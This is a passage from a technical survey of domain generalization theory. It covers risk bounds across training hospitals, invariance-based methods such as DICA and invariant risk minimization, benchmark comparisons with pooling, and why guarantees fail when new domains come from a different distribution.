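A list may also include a coincidence. If all $n$ training patients at the clinic happen to be left-handed, the algorithm will miss a right-handed patient from the same leaf. For this to happen, the new patient must be the only one of $n+1$ patients who is right-handed. By symmetry, the probability of this is at most $1/(n+1)$. There are $2b$ possible attribute values, so coincidences add at most $2b/(n+1)$. The expected error is therefore less than

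$$\frac sN+\frac{2b}n.$$

With 10 leaves, 50 attributes, 200 clinics and 2,000 patients per clinic, this is 10%.

Running the algorithm takes little more time than reading the data. Without the assumption about leaves, the fastest method known to Garg and colleagues took time $b^{O(\log s)}$. The reduction in the number of domains is much smaller. An exhaustive search for a small tree that fits one patient from each clinic would need at most about $s\ln b/\varepsilon$ clinics for an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with about $s/\varepsilon$ here. The $s/N$ term has the same cause as the error in the opening example, where a learner could only guess the diagnosis for a type of patient it had never seen. The algorithm is of limited practical use because few real clinics see only patients with the same diagnosis.

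For noisy labels, Garg and colleagues assume that one correct classifier applies everywhere but each hospital records wrong labels at its own rate, always below 50%. Their algorithm trains a noise-tolerant classifier at each hospital and uses it to relabel one held-out patient there. This produces $N$ examples whose labels are almost certainly correct, and an ordinary algorithm can learn from them. Garg and colleagues' method needs a lot of data from each hospital, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could work with a constant number of patients per hospital.

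### Fewer domains from a stronger assumption

Feature selection can reduce the number of training domains needed and the computing time. Garg and colleagues assume that some reliable features determine the label exactly and have the same distribution in every domain. Each reliable feature's correlation with the label is above $1.1\beta$, for some known $\beta$. Any other feature has a correlation below $0.9\beta$ in more than 10% of domains. The algorithm keeps the features whose correlation is at least $\beta$ in every training domain, then trains a classifier on them.

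An unreliable feature passes this test only if none of the $N$ domains exposes it, which happens with probability below $0.9^N$. With 547 features, 111 domains keep the chance of missing even one unreliable feature below 0.5%, if the correlations are known accurately. Once the algorithm has found the reliable features, the domains look identical, and the remaining error depends only on the total number of examples. The number of domains needed therefore does not depend on the target error.

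This does not contradict the lower bound for covariate shift, even though the posterior is the same in every domain in both settings. That bound relies on hard problems in which each domain contains a different input, and the assumption that the reliable features have the same distribution in every domain rules these problems out.

Garg and colleagues tested a similar method on web pages from computer science departments, using 547 words as features to tell faculty pages from student pages. They trained on 711 pages from four universities and tested on 2,054 pages from about 100 others. Their method penalized words whose correlation with the label varied between universities, and it generally had a lower error than choosing words by correlation alone. One such word was "19", which was strongly associated with student pages because the files included download times and some universities' student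 pages had been downloaded at 7 p.m.

The experiment supports the general idea more than the theorem. Four universities are far fewer than 111. Also, 47% of the test pages were faculty pages, compared with 20 to 24% at the training universities. Under the theorem's assumptions, that share would be the same everywhere.

### How many examples each domain needs

One labelled example per domain is enough to learn a predictor with low average risk, provided there are enough domains. Garg and colleagues show this by discarding all but the first example from each domain. The remaining $N$ examples, one per domain, are independent draws from the mixture of all domains, so ordinary learning theory applies with $N$ as the sample size.

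A guarantee for each domain separately needs much more data. Dwork and colleagues require a learner to do about as well on any new domain as the worst predictor in the class that meets an error limit on every training domain. For the hardest classes of VC dimension $d$, this takes on the order of $Nd$ labelled examples across the $N$ training domains, or $d$ per domain. Finding a predictor that only has to do well on the training domains can take as few as $N+d$ in total. A labelled sample from the new domain does not reduce the worst-case requirement until it has on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated excess error, and by then the learner could train on that sample alone.

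In practice, the best number of examples per domain depends on costs. Suppose adding a hospital costs $C$ times as much as labelling one patient, and the aim is to estimate the average risk of a finished predictor. The variance derived earlier was $\sigma_b^2/N+\sigma_w^2/(Nn)$, where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations between and within domains. For a fixed budget, it is smallest when

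$$n=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt C.$$

With the earlier values of $\sigma_b=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=0.4$, the best number of patients per hospital is about 126 if adding a hospital costs as much as labelling 1,000 patients. It falls to four if adding a hospital costs the same as labelling one patient.

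## How the bounds relate to invariance-based methods

Pooling and marginal transfer learning are designed for low risk on domains like those in the training data. Invariance-based methods are designed to find something that stays the same across the training domains, in the hope that it will also hold in domains unlike them. Both approaches learn from several domains, such as hospitals, and papers often compare them on the same benchmarks, but they rely on different assumptions.

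### What stays the same

Let $\Phi(x)$ be features computed from the input $x$, for instance by the early layers of a neural network. An invariance-based method can try to keep the distribution of these features, the posterior given the features, or the risk constant across domains.

Muandet and colleagues work with the distribution of the features. They measure how much it differs between training domains by the distributional variance,

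$$V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big\|\Psi(P_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\Psi(P_j)\Big\|^2,$$

where $\Psi$ is the kernel mean embedding described earlier. With a Gaussian kernel, $V$ is zero only if the distributions are identical. Their algorithm, domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), looks for features with a small $V$ that still carry information about the label. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all $Nn$ training inputs and $L$ the same for the labels. Each column of a matrix $B$ defines one feature as a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. DICA solves

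$$\max_B\ \frac{\frac1{Nn}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(B^\top L(L+Nn\,e\,I)^{-1}K^2B\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\!\big(B^\top KQKB\big)+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(B^\top KB\big)},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $e$ is a small smoothing constant. The numerator measures how much of the variation in the features the labels explain. In the denominator, $Q$ is a matrix of fixed weights that makes the first term equal to the distributional variance of the features, and the second term penalizes complicated features. The solution comes from a standard eigenvalue problem.

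Matching feature distributions is costly when the share of ill patients varies. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at one hospital and 40% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses only them must call the same share $r$ of patients ill at both. Its error is then at least $|r-0.1|$ at one hospital and $|r-0.4|$ at the other, so its average error is at least 15%, even if the original inputs identify every ill patient. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* makes the same general criticism of methods based on invariant features. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis*, avoid the problem by matching distributions separately within each of the $c$ classes. They minimize

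$$\frac{1}{c\binom N2}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\ \sum_{i<i'}\big\|\Psi(P_i^{(j)})-\Psi(P_{i'}^{(j)})\big\|^2,$$

where $P_i^{(j)}$ is the distribution of inputs with label $j$ in domain $i$, while keeping the classes apart from one another.

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, looks for a constant posterior instead. As Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) explain in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, it assumes that a change of domain can alter any part of the process that generates the data except the mechanism by which the label's direct causes produce it. For each set $S$ of input variables, the method tests whether

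$$P_1(Y\mid X_S)=P_2(Y\mid X_S)=\dots=P_N(Y\mid X_S),$$

and it returns the variables that appear in every set that passes.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the features instead of choosing among given variables. It looks for features on which one classifier $w$ is optimal in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_{P_i}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_{P_i}(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

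*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls a predictor that meets this constraint an invariant predictor. The constraint makes the problem very hard to solve, so the practical version drops it and adds $\lambda\|\nabla_w R_{P_i}(w\circ\Phi)\|^2$ to each domain's risk. For a convex loss and a linear $w$, this penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal for the domain.

Risk extrapolation, from Krueger and colleagues in 2020, tries to equalize the risks themselves:

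$$\min_f\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_{P_i}(f)+\lambda\operatorname{Var}\big(R_{P_1}(f),\dots,R_{P_N}(f)\big).$$

Penalizing the standard deviation instead of the variance gives the normal version of quantile risk minimization described earlier.

### An example with one stable and one unstable feature

Suppose

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X_2=\beta Y+\eta,$$

where $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent standard normals and $\beta$ depends on the domain. $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect, such as a blood test that responds to a disease. At most hospitals $\beta=1$, but some laboratories report the test on a reversed scale, so that $\beta=-1$. Under squared loss, the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the domain risk

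$$(1-a-b\beta)^2+(1-b\beta)^2+b^2.$$

A learner that trains only on hospitals with $\beta=1$ gives each feature a weight of one half. Its risk is 0.5 at those hospitals and 3.5 at hospitals with $\beta=-1$. The invariant predictor $X_1$ has a risk of 1 at both kinds of hospital. If a share $p$ of all hospitals have $\beta=-1$ and the rest have $\beta=1$, the fitted predictor's average risk is $0.5+3p$, which is lower than that of $X_1$ when $p<1/6$.

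Pooled training data would normally include some of the reversed hospitals, so the pooled predictor would rely less on $X_2$. The table shows the results with unlimited data when $p=10\%$.

| Predictor | Risk at $\beta=1$ | Risk at $\beta=-1$ | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted at $\beta=1$: $\frac12X_1+\frac12X_2$ | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.80 |
| Linear pooling: $0.73X_1+0.34X_2$ | 0.56 | 2.28 | 0.73 |
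| Invariant: $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marginal transfer: $\frac12X_1+\frac\beta2X_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With enough data, pooling cannot have a higher average risk than $X_1$, because $X_1$ is one of the predictors available to it. Marginal transfer does best because the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_2$ equals $\beta$, so the kind of hospital can be identified from unlabelled data. Twenty patients are enough to get the sign right more than 99% of the time. But the learner must have trained on both kinds of hospital to learn how to use a negative covariance when predicting the label.

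The methods also differ from one another in this example. The only linear features with the same distribution at both kinds of hospital are multiples of $X_1$ and multiples of $X_2$, since $X_2$ has variance 3 whether $\beta$ is 1 or $-1$. If 5% of the training hospitals are reversed, predicting from $X_2$ alone gives an average risk of 0.92. A method that matched the distribution of one linear feature and then minimized the pooled risk would therefore choose $X_2$, even though its relation to the label reverses.

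Invariant causal prediction rejects $X_2$, but it does not return $X_1$ either. It returns only the variables that belong to every set that passes its test, and the empty set passes because the label has the same distribution at every hospital. If the variance of $X_1$ also differed between hospitals, the empty set would fail and the method would return $X_1$. IRM with a linear feature finds $X_1$ from one hospital of each kind, given unlimited data.

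Marginal transfer relies on the differences between feature distributions that DICA is designed to remove. Once a method has reduced the inputs to $X_1$, the unlabelled data have the same distribution at every hospital, so no predictor can recover $\beta$ from them.

### Assumptions about sampling and assumptions about mechanisms

The bounds on average risk assume nothing about $\beta$. They would hold even if $\beta$ reversed at half of all hospitals, or if no invariant predictor existed, as long as the new hospital came from the same $\mu$ as the training hospitals. By contrast, the risk of $X_1$ is 1 only if the mechanism stays the same, with $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$ and the same noise, but this holds even at hospitals that $\mu$ never produces. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not assume that the parameters that vary between domains, such as the mean of an unstable feature, come from any distribution.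 They want to minimize the worst-case risk, and they say explicitly that they are not trying to minimize the average risk over domains because pooling already does that.

Suppose the share of reversed hospitals rises after training. The pooled predictor in the table, trained when the share was 10%, still has a lower average risk than $X_1$ until the share reaches about 26%. The bounds don't identify this threshold, because they apply only while the share stays at 10%. If the share does stay near 10%, the average risk of using $X_1$ is about 0.27 higher than that of the pooled predictor.

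The two assumptions also lead to opposite ways of recruiting training hospitals. If only 1% of hospitals are reversed, a random sample of ten includes a reversed one about 10% of the time. Missing them hardly matters for average risk, since even the predictor fitted at $\beta=1$ averages 0.53. But without a reversed hospital, the training data contain no evidence that $X_2$ is unstable, so a researcher looking for an invariant predictor should deliberately include one. Doing so would break the random sampling that the bounds require.

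### Equal risk in every domain

If a predictor has the same risk $r$ on every domain that $\mu$ can produce, its average and worst-case risks are both $r$. Any upper bound on the average then also bounds the worst case, as Li and colleagues point out. Estimating $r$ also becomes much easier. The variance of the measured risk was $\sigma_b^2/N+\sigma_w^2/(Nn)$, and only the second term remains when $\sigma_b=0$. Data from 100,000 patients at one hospital then estimate $r$ as precisely as data from 1,000 patients at each of 100 hospitals.

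It is difficult to know whether the risk is constant. Li and colleagues caution that minimizing the variance between training domains does not necessarily minimize it across $\mu$. A method that has equalized the risks at ten training hospitals may have overfitted to them, so checking whether the risks are equal elsewhere still requires new hospitals.

Sometimes the design of the predictor guarantees invariance without any checking. Suppose domains differ only by transformations such as shifting an image. Suppose also that no such transformation changes the expected loss of any predictor in the class by more than $\kappa$. Gouk and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the class then satisfies

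$$R_\mu(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\hat{\mathcal R}_{Nn}(\mathcal F)+\kappa+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Nn}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ replaces both terms that depended on $N$ alone. For ten hospitals with 10,000 patients each, $\kappa=0.02$, $\delta=0.05$ and a class as complex as the earlier linear one, the margin is 0.04, compared with 1.94 under the general bound.

The bound's smaller margin holds only if every predictor in the class is invariant. Gouk and colleagues stress that it does not hold if the learner starts with a larger class and uses the training data to pick out the predictors that look invariant. They suggest learning the features from separate unlabelled data instead. IRM and risk extrapolation select invariant predictors from the training data, so this bound does not cover them.

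### How many domains reveal an invariant predictor

If $\beta$ in the example is instead 1 in one training domain and 2 in the other, IRM cannot single out $X_1$, even with unlimited data from both. The predictor $f=(X_2-X_1)/2$ also meets IRM's constraint, since the mean label given $f$ equals $f$ in both domains. Its risk is 1.5 at $\beta=1$ and 0.5 at $\beta=2$, so its average risk is 1, the same as that of $X_1$. But at a new hospital with $\beta=-1$, its risk is 6.5.

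Risk extrapolation would reject this predictor because its risks differ, but with a heavy variance penalty it selects $(X_1+X_2)/2$, which has a risk of 3.5 at $\beta=-1$. That predictor has a risk of 0.5 in both training domains, so it incurs no penalty, and its average risk is half that of $X_1$. Pooling the same two domains gives $0.4X_1+0.4X_2$, which has a risk of 3.1 at $\beta=-1$. In this case, both methods can do worse than pooling on the kind of hospital they are meant to protect against.

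A third training domain with another value of $\beta$ solves both problems. For any predictor that uses $X_2$, the domain risk is quadratic in $\beta$, so it cannot be the same at three different values of $\beta$. The IRM condition is also a quadratic equation in $\beta$, so it cannot hold at three values either. Two training domains would have been enough if their values of $\beta$ had been 1 and $-1$, so the result depends on which domains the learner sees as well as how many.

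Rosenfeld and colleagues derive a general threshold on the number of training domains, $N$, for a classification model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features are normal with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every domain, while the $d_e$ environmental features have mean $y\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in domain $i$. The learner observes a mixture of all the features. If the mixture is linear and the learner has unlimited data, IRM finds the best predictor based on the invariant features when $N>d_e$, but relies on environmental features when $N\le d_e$.

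The reason is that environmental features can combine to look invariant. For a vector of weights $q$, the combined feature $z$ has mean $y\,q\cdot\mu_i$ and variance $\|q\|^2\sigma_i^2$, so the log-odds of the label are a constant plus

$$\frac{2\,q\cdot\mu_i}{\|q\|^2\sigma_i^2}\,z.$$

The slope is the same in every training domain if $q\cdot\mu_i=k\sigma_i^2$ for some constant $k$. That gives $N$ linear equations for the $d_e$ weights, and they generally have a solution when $N\le d_e$.

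For instance, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1, and their means for ill patients are $(2,0)$ at one training hospital and $(0,2)$ at the other. Their sum has mean 2 and variance 2 for ill patients at both hospitals. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, a classifier that uses this sum is wrong 8% of the time at both. If there is one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1, a classifier that uses only that feature is wrong 16% of the time, so training favors the sum. At a new hospital where the means are $(-2,0)$, the classifier that uses the sum is wrong 92% of the time. Adding that hospital to the training data would show that the sum is unstable.

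Unlike the requirements of the bounds on average risk, this requirement does not depend on the target error and grows with the number of unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect images to have far more unstable features than there are training domains, and several standard benchmarks have only three training domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including risk extrapolation.

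When the mixture is nonlinear, having more domains than environmental features is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost satisfies IRM's penalized objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training domains. But it behaves like the pooled predictor on nearly all points from a domain whose environmental means are far enough from those in training. If the environmental features are reversed in that domain, its accuracy is close to zero. The construction is possible because the points of a high-dimensional normal distribution lie close to a thin shell around the mean. A flexible predictor can therefore apply one rule inside the training domains' shells and another outside them.

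This proves that a bad solution exists without showing that training would find it. Still, a low IRM penalty on the training data cannot rule out such a solution. The bounds on average risk don't rule it out either, because a class that includes such predictors is very complex, so the complexity terms stay large until there are many domains.

When domains are similar, instability is also hard to detect with limited data. In the regression example, the best weight on $X_1$ is 0.50 at $\beta=1$ and 0.55 at $\beta=0.9$, and it takes about 2,250 patients per domain for this difference to reach two standard errors. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) compares how much data IRM and pooling need. Its bounds apply only to finite classes of predictors, which, as Li and colleagues note, excludes linear models and neural networks.

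Under covariate shift, we have less reason to expect pooling and IRM to differ. The posterior given the full input is the same in every domain, so if the class contains the best predictor, both methods can converge to it. This fits the earlier result that no method can improve on pooling's rate in that setting.

### Bounds that include a measure of invariance

Unlike the general bound of Li and colleagues, the one that Muandet and colleagues prove for DICA depends on the distributional variance. Write $V_B=\operatorname{tr}(B^\top KQKB)$ for the distributional variance of the features and $S_B=\operatorname{tr}(B^\top KB)$ for their complexity, the two terms in the denominator of DICA's objective. With equal domain sizes, the largest squared gap between average risk and training risk, over all predictors with norm at most 1, is at most

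$$c_1\frac{V_B}{N}+S_B\left(c_2\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+2\ln N}{n}+\frac{c_3\ln(1/\delta)+c_4}{N}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c_1$ to $c_4$ are constants.

Features that vary less between domains therefore give a smaller bound. But even if $V_B$ is zero, the last term is of order $1/N$, so the gap can be of order $1/\sqrt N$. Invariance improves the constant but not the rate. The theorem also bounds only the gap, not the training risk. DICA's numerator should keep that risk low by preserving information about the label, but Muandet and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved this.

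In the curvature bound of Wang and colleagues, introduced earlier, invariance affects how much a single training domain can matter. The proof bounds the effect of replacing one of the $N$ training domains, $P$, with another, $P'$. Let $\nu$ be the average distribution of the features across domains.

1. The replacement changes the largest gap between average risk and mean training-domain risk by at most $1/N$ times the largest difference in any predictor's risk between $P$ and $P'$.

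2. If the loss changes by at most one unit per unit of distance in the feature space, this difference is at most the Wasserstein distance between the two feature distributions.

3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from $P$ to $\nu$ plus the distance from $\nu$ to $P'$. In a space with curvature at least $K>0$, each of these is at most $\sqrt{2H/K}$, where $H$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the domain from $\nu$.

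4. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a domain's density to that of $\nu$, and let $C$ be the largest average of $\rho^2$ under $\nu$ for any domain. Then $H\le C-1$, so the replacement changes the gap by at most $\frac{2\sqrt2}{N}\sqrt{(C-1)/K}$.

The curvature $K$ depends on both the feature space and $\nu$. If $\nu$ is normal with variance $s^2$ in every direction, then $K=1/s^2$. Wang and colleagues define the invariance of the features as $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which grows as the domains become more alike.

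Applying McDiarmid's inequality to step 4 gives the confidence term quoted earlier, which is $6\sqrt{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)/(NK)}$ with its constant. This is smaller than the corresponding term in the bound of Li and colleagues, $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, only if $C-1<K/8$. When $\nu$ is standard normal, $K=1$, and the condition fails for a domain whose mean differs by more than about a third of a standard deviation.

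The condition in step 2 also means that higher curvature helps only if the classifier's sensitivity stays limited. Shrinking all the features by a factor of ten multiplies $K$ by 100, but a classifier with weights ten times as large then makes the same predictions as before. Its loss changes ten times as fast with distance, which cancels the gain.

This makes the experiments harder to interpret. The gap usually shrank as curvature rose, but Wang and colleagues controlled curvature by placing the features on several spheres of radius $R$, each with curvature $1/R^2$. The theorem requires a curvature bound for the whole feature space, and they controlled only the curvature of the individual spheres, whose centres the network learns. They also found that features on a single small sphere were harder to train because they had less capacity. A smaller gap could therefore reflect a simpler model,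 as the ordinary complexity bounds would predict.

The faulty 2024 theorem discussed earlier comes from Gouk and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues restate it accurately. The original proof bounds only the expected error from sampling hospitals, then combines this with a high-probability bound on the error from sampling patients. The curvature bound has a separate confidence term for the draw of domains, so it avoids this fault.

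### Comparisons with pooling

Muandet and colleagues tested DICA on blood samples from 30 transplant patients, leaving out one patient at a time, and on the Parkinson's recordings described earlier. They trained predictors on the raw inputs, on features from kernel principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores both labels and domains, and on DICA features. Some predictors only pooled the data from the training domains, while others also used each domain's marginal.

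| Task | Raw inputs | Kernel PCA | DICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, pooling (accuracy) | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Blood cells, with marginal (accuracy) | 93.2% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Parkinson's total score, pooling (error) | 12.67 | 11.20 | 11.05 |
| Parkinson's total score, with marginal (error) | 11.50 | 11.22 | 10.02 |

DICA gave the best result in every row, and combining it with the marginal worked best on both tasks. The two can work together because DICA reduces the differences between feature distributions without eliminating them. On the blood samples with the marginal, DICA also cut the standard deviation of accuracy from 7.2 to 3.8 points. The evidence is still weak, because kernel PCA accounts for nearly all of the gain for pooling on the Parkinson's data, and Muandet and colleagues report that DICA's advantage there was not statistically significant.

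IRM can improve on pooling when the training data contain a strong misleading feature. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares methods on small artificial problems, including two versions of coloured MNIST. The table gives the classification loss in the test domain for two ways of optimizing IRM and for an oracle.

| Problem | Pooling | IRM, penalty method | IRM, second method | Oracle |
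|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic classification | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Coloured MNIST, version a | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Coloured MNIST, version b | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

A classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half for every input has a loss of 0.69. IRM with the penalty method also had a loss of 0.69 in training on all three problems, so it had apparently learned to ignore the input. Such a predictor is perfectly invariant, and it beats pooling here only because pooling learned something misleading. The second method learned something useful on two of the three problems but did not match the oracle.

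On more realistic data, the advantage over pooling largely disappeared. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used their DomainBed suite to compare nine algorithms on seven data sets under the same conditions, with three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings. They argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Carefully tuned pooling matched or beat the best specialized methods across the data sets.

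A method can make its predictions more stable and still have a higher risk on new domains, so these comparisons don't show that invariance is useless. The risk on a new domain is the training risk plus the gap between the two, and a penalty that shrinks the gap may raise the training risk by more. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, found this pattern in published results on WILDS. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features, had a smaller gap than pooling on seven of nine problems, but pooling performed better on new domains in seven of the nine. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) also lists underfitting the training data among the ways these methods fail.

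Sener and Koltun therefore propose minimizing the penalty only among predictors that already have the lowest training risk:

$$\min_f\ \text{penalty}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\in\arg\min_{f'}\hat R(f').$$

Large neural networks usually have many solutions with equally low training risk, so one can use the penalty to choose between them. This approach improved results on new domains when applied to CORAL, risk extrapolation and a third method.

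Sener and Koltun's method would not help in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, where only one linear predictor minimizes the pooled risk. The constraint allows only that predictor, so the penalty has no effect. If 10% of the training hospitals are reversed, the predictor gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.34. Sener and Koltun accept this limitation. Their method is meant for problems where one predictor can do as well as possible on both the training domains and the new ones. In the example, a predictor that uses only $X_1$ is stable, but it is less accurate than it could be at the hospitals where $X_2$ is informative.

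## Why the guarantee fails outside the distribution of domains

The bounds on average risk treat the test domain as one more draw from $\mu$. Their proofs compare the training hospitals with $R_\mu(f)$, and this works because the risk at each training hospital has expected value $R_\mu(f)$. If new hospitals come from a different distribution $\mu'$, the quantity that matters is $R_{\mu'}(f)$, and

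$$R_{\mu'}(f)-\hat R(f)=\big[R_{\mu'}(f)-R_\mu(f)\big]+\big[R_\mu(f)-\hat R(f)\big].$$

The bounds still control the second bracket. The first depends on how $\mu'$ differs from $\mu$ and does not change with the number of training domains. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025) makes the same point about image generators, where only the meta-distribution connects the training tasks to the target unless we assume that the tasks are diverse enough to cover it.

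### When the two distributions overlap

The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\mu')$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\mu'$ give to any set of domains. For a loss between 0 and $B$,

$$|R_{\mu'}(f)-R_\mu(f)|\le B\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\mu').$$

To prove this, let $m$ and $m'$ be the densities of the two distributions. The difference in average risk is then the integral of $R_P(f)\,(m'-m)$ over all domains. Only domains with $m'>m$ contribute positively. The risk there is at most $B$, and the integral of $m'-m$ over those domains is the total variation distance. Swapping $\mu$ and $\mu'$ bounds the difference in the other direction.

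A different bound applies if $\mu'$ never makes any set of domains more than $\Lambda$ times as likely as $\mu$ does. Then $m'\le\Lambda m$ everywhere, and since the loss is never negative,

$$R_{\mu'}(f)=\int R_P(f)\,m'\ \le\ \Lambda\int R_P(f)\,m=\Lambda R_\mu(f).$$

The earlier program errs on 2% of patients at 90% of hospitals and on 20% at the rest, for an average of 3.8%. If the share of difficult hospitals rises from 10% to 30%, the average becomes 7.4%. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the first bound gives an upper limit of 23.8%. With $\Lambda=3$, the second gives 11.4%. The second bound also applies to the share of hospitals where a program fails, so a guarantee that it fails at no more than 5% of hospitals weakens to no more than 15%.

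Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between a data set from the source population and one from the target population. When the loss is between 0 and 1 and training uses only source domains, the shift adds at least $\sqrt{D/2}$ to their bound, however many domains there are. In the example, this is 24 percentage points if each data set is large enough to reveal which kind of hospital it came from. Their bound allows new kinds of domain to appear in the target population, which would make $\Lambda$ infinite, but it requires that any data the source population can produce could also come from the target.

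If $\mu$ and $\mu'$ have disjoint supports, the total variation distance is 1. The first bound then allows the risk to rise by $B$, which is no restriction, and no finite $\Lambda$ exists. But the risk may still change very little. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at every training hospital and 11% at every new one, and nothing else differs. The supports are disjoint, but the risk of any predictor changes by at most $0.01B$. Total variation between meta-distributions ignores how similar the hospitals are. For a predictor that uses only $x$, we can instead use the distance between the two mixtures of patients, which is 0.01 here, but calculating it requires labelled data from the new hospitals.

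### Two worlds with the same training data

To see why some further assumption is necessary, imagine two worlds in which the training hospitals are identical. In one world, the new hospital is $Q$. In the other, it is $\bar Q$, which has the same patients as $Q$ but the opposite diagnoses. A learner sees labelled data from the training hospitals and perhaps unlabelled data from the new one, and all of this has the same distribution in both worlds. So the learner's choice of predictor has the same distribution too. Any predictor is right about a patient in exactly one of the worlds, so

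$$R_Q(f)+R_{\bar Q}(f)=1,$$

and the expected error is at least 50% in one of them. Tossing a coin does equally well.

If a share $s$ of the hospitals in $\mu'$ are of this new kind and the rest come from $\mu$, then by the same argument no algorithm can guarantee an average error below $s/2$. The total variation bound allows an increase of up to $s$, so it is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee for such a shift.

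This argument also holds under covariate shift, where all domains share the same posterior over labels given inputs. Suppose all the training hospitals treat adults and the new one treats children. Two conflicting sets of diagnoses for the children can each be consistent with a shared posterior, because the training data contain no children. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method has to assume that something stays the same between training and test domains, and that methods differ in what they assume.

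### Three ways to lose the guarantee

A rare domain can lie inside the support of $\mu$ and still have a high error. In the earlier example where 1% of hospitals record diagnoses in reverse, a program that is perfect everywhere else gets every patient wrong at those hospitals, yet its average error is 1%. *Representation via Representations* (2020) gives a guarantee that also covers rare domains, provided each is close to some domain that $\mu$ produces with at least a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, there are at most ten such common domains, and 51 random training domains include all of them with 95% probability. The reversed hospitals don't meet this condition because no common hospital resembles them.

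A domain outside the support of the training distribution $\mu$ is a harder problem because no number of draws from $\mu$ would include it. For example, a laboratory might introduce a reversed scale after training has finished. The two-worlds argument then applies unless the learner knows something else about the new domain.

The guarantee can also fail when the training domains were not drawn at random, even if the new domain is ordinary. Suppose 90% of a country's hospitals are rural, but all the training hospitals are urban. A program with an error of 4% at urban hospitals and 14% at rural ones has a national average error of 13%, but the estimate from the training hospitals would be 4%. If the training set includes a few rural hospitals, weighting can correct the estimate, as it does in survey statistics. But with 18 urban and two rural hospitals, the two rural ones receive 90% of the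 weight, and the effective sample size is only about 2.5 equally weighted hospitals.

This problem is extreme in benchmarks. A typical test on PACS, which *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) uses as its illustration, trains on sketches, cartoons and art paintings and holds out the photos. We could define $\mu$ as the uniform distribution over these four styles, but then three independent training draws would include the test style 58% of the time, whereas the benchmark always excludes it. The benchmark's results describe transfer between these four styles, and the bounds give no guarantee for a fifth.

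### The reversal in ColoredMNIST

In the standard version of ColoredMNIST, colour predicts the label well in both training domains but usually predicts the wrong label in the test domain. Researchers often write these domains as +90%, +80% and −90%. The table shows the error from following colour or shape alone.

| Predictor | Error at +90% | Error at +80% | Error at −90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |
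| Follows shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Wang and colleagues report that in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, even the best algorithm did no better than random guessing on the test domain under any of three rules for choosing its settings. More training domains would help only if colour were misleading in some of them.

Even including reversed domains in $\mu$ may not be enough. If 10% of the training domains are like the test domain and the rest are split evenly between the other two, a predictor that uses colour has an average error of 22.5%, compared with 25% for one that uses shape. Colour gives the lower average error on the pooled domains until the share of reversed domains exceeds 13%. The failure comes from training for the average under $\mu$ and then testing on one domain that $\mu$ rarely or never produces.

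Unlabelled test images can show that the domain is unfamiliar, as in the earlier detector experiment, but not whether to trust colour or shape. Flipping every label in the −90% domain gives a domain where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape only 25%, yet the unlabelled images have exactly the same distribution. A classifier that follows shape has an error of 25% in the original domain and 75% in the flipped one. People think the original is the natural one because they know that a digit is defined by its shape, but the two training domains do not contain that knowledge.

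### Staying near a mixture of the training domains

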